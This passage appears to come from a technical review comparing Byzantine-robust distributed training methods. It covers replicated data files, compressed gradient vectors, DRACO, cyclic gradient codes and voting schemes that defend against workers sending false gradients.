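where β² now limits the average squared deviation of the files' gradients from their mean, and κ is the constant for the aggregation rule. The corresponding limit without replication is of the order β²κ. For 100 workers, 35 attackers and κ = 1.5, the replicated scheme has the lower figure from l = 3 upwards. (The theorem's own condition requires l ≥ 4.) Going from three files per worker to 20 reduces the figure by about 65%. These formulas omit constant factors, so the point at which replication starts to pay off is only approximate.

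Both methods lose the exact gradient that a vote can recover, unless every worker computes everything. Every attacker's vector also reaches the aggregation rule, whereas a vote removes most false gradients beforehand. Because honest workers' vectors differ, a difference between two workers no longer proves that one of them sent a false vector.

But the methods don't require copies to match exactly, and an adversary gains nothing by concentrating attackers on one file, because the methods don't vote on individual files. Neither paper compares its method with voting in small groups, where each worker also sends one vector. With nine copies of each file and 20 random attackers among about 100 workers, attackers would win fewer than 2% of the votes, so voting would have been a strong baseline for random attackers who change at each step, as in the MNIST experiment.

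### Compressing the vectors

Li and colleagues reduce traffic further by having each worker compress its average before sending it. In their tests, each worker sends 30 randomly chosen entries of its 100-entry vector, multiplied by 100/30, and the server sets the rest to zero. The compressed vector equals the original on average, but its expected squared error is 2.3 times the original's squared length.

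Li and colleagues tested the compressed method on a linear regression with 100 workers, 30 of them attackers, and only three files per worker. Replication improved the results of both aggregation rules they tried. With a trimmed mean, the compressed method was still slightly worse than an unreplicated method designed for compressed vectors. It was clearly better than that method when the server first replaced each vector with the average of its nearest neighbours.

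The convergence theorem for compressed vectors doesn't cover this test, because with these numbers its condition requires κ to be below about 0.003. The lower bound of Bareilles and colleagues implies that no rule can achieve a κ much below 0.75 with 30 attackers among 100 workers. Random compression also works against the purpose of overlapping files, because two honest workers with the same average pick different entries to send, so their messages differ.

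Li and colleagues left DRACO out of this comparison because they consider it incompatible with compression. Compression is a problem for DRACO's cyclic code, which relies on exact relations between the workers' weighted sums. But groups could still vote if the server told all members of a group to send the same entries, since identical gradients would then stay identical after compression.

Work on slow workers supports the distinction between plain and weighted sums. *Binary Cyclic Gradient Coding* (Ou-azzou, Kissami and Bergou, 2026) compared codes in which workers send plain sums with codes that need carefully chosen weights. In tests with 100 workers on four data sets, each worker kept 5% of the entries of its vector. The paper's plain-sum code stayed within 0.022 of its uncompressed score, while the weighted codes diverged. To recover the total from weighted vectors, the server multiplies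 them by coefficients that can be large, which magnifies the compression error.

The code of Ou-azzou and colleagues tolerates workers that don't respond but has no defence against false results. A vote could provide one. With 15 workers and r = 3, each worker sends the sum of the gradients for three consecutive files out of 15. Workers 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13 together cover every file once, so their vectors add up to the total gradient. So do the vectors from the five workers starting with worker 2 and the five starting with worker 3.

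The server therefore gets three versions of the total, and one attacker can falsify only one of them. The honest totals would differ by rounding error because the server adds the files in different groupings, and after compression they would not match at all. This vote would also fail more easily than a vote in groups, because two colluding attackers in different sets of five could add the same error to two of the totals and control the entire update. Two random attackers would be in different sets 71% of the time, but in the same group of three only 14% of the time.
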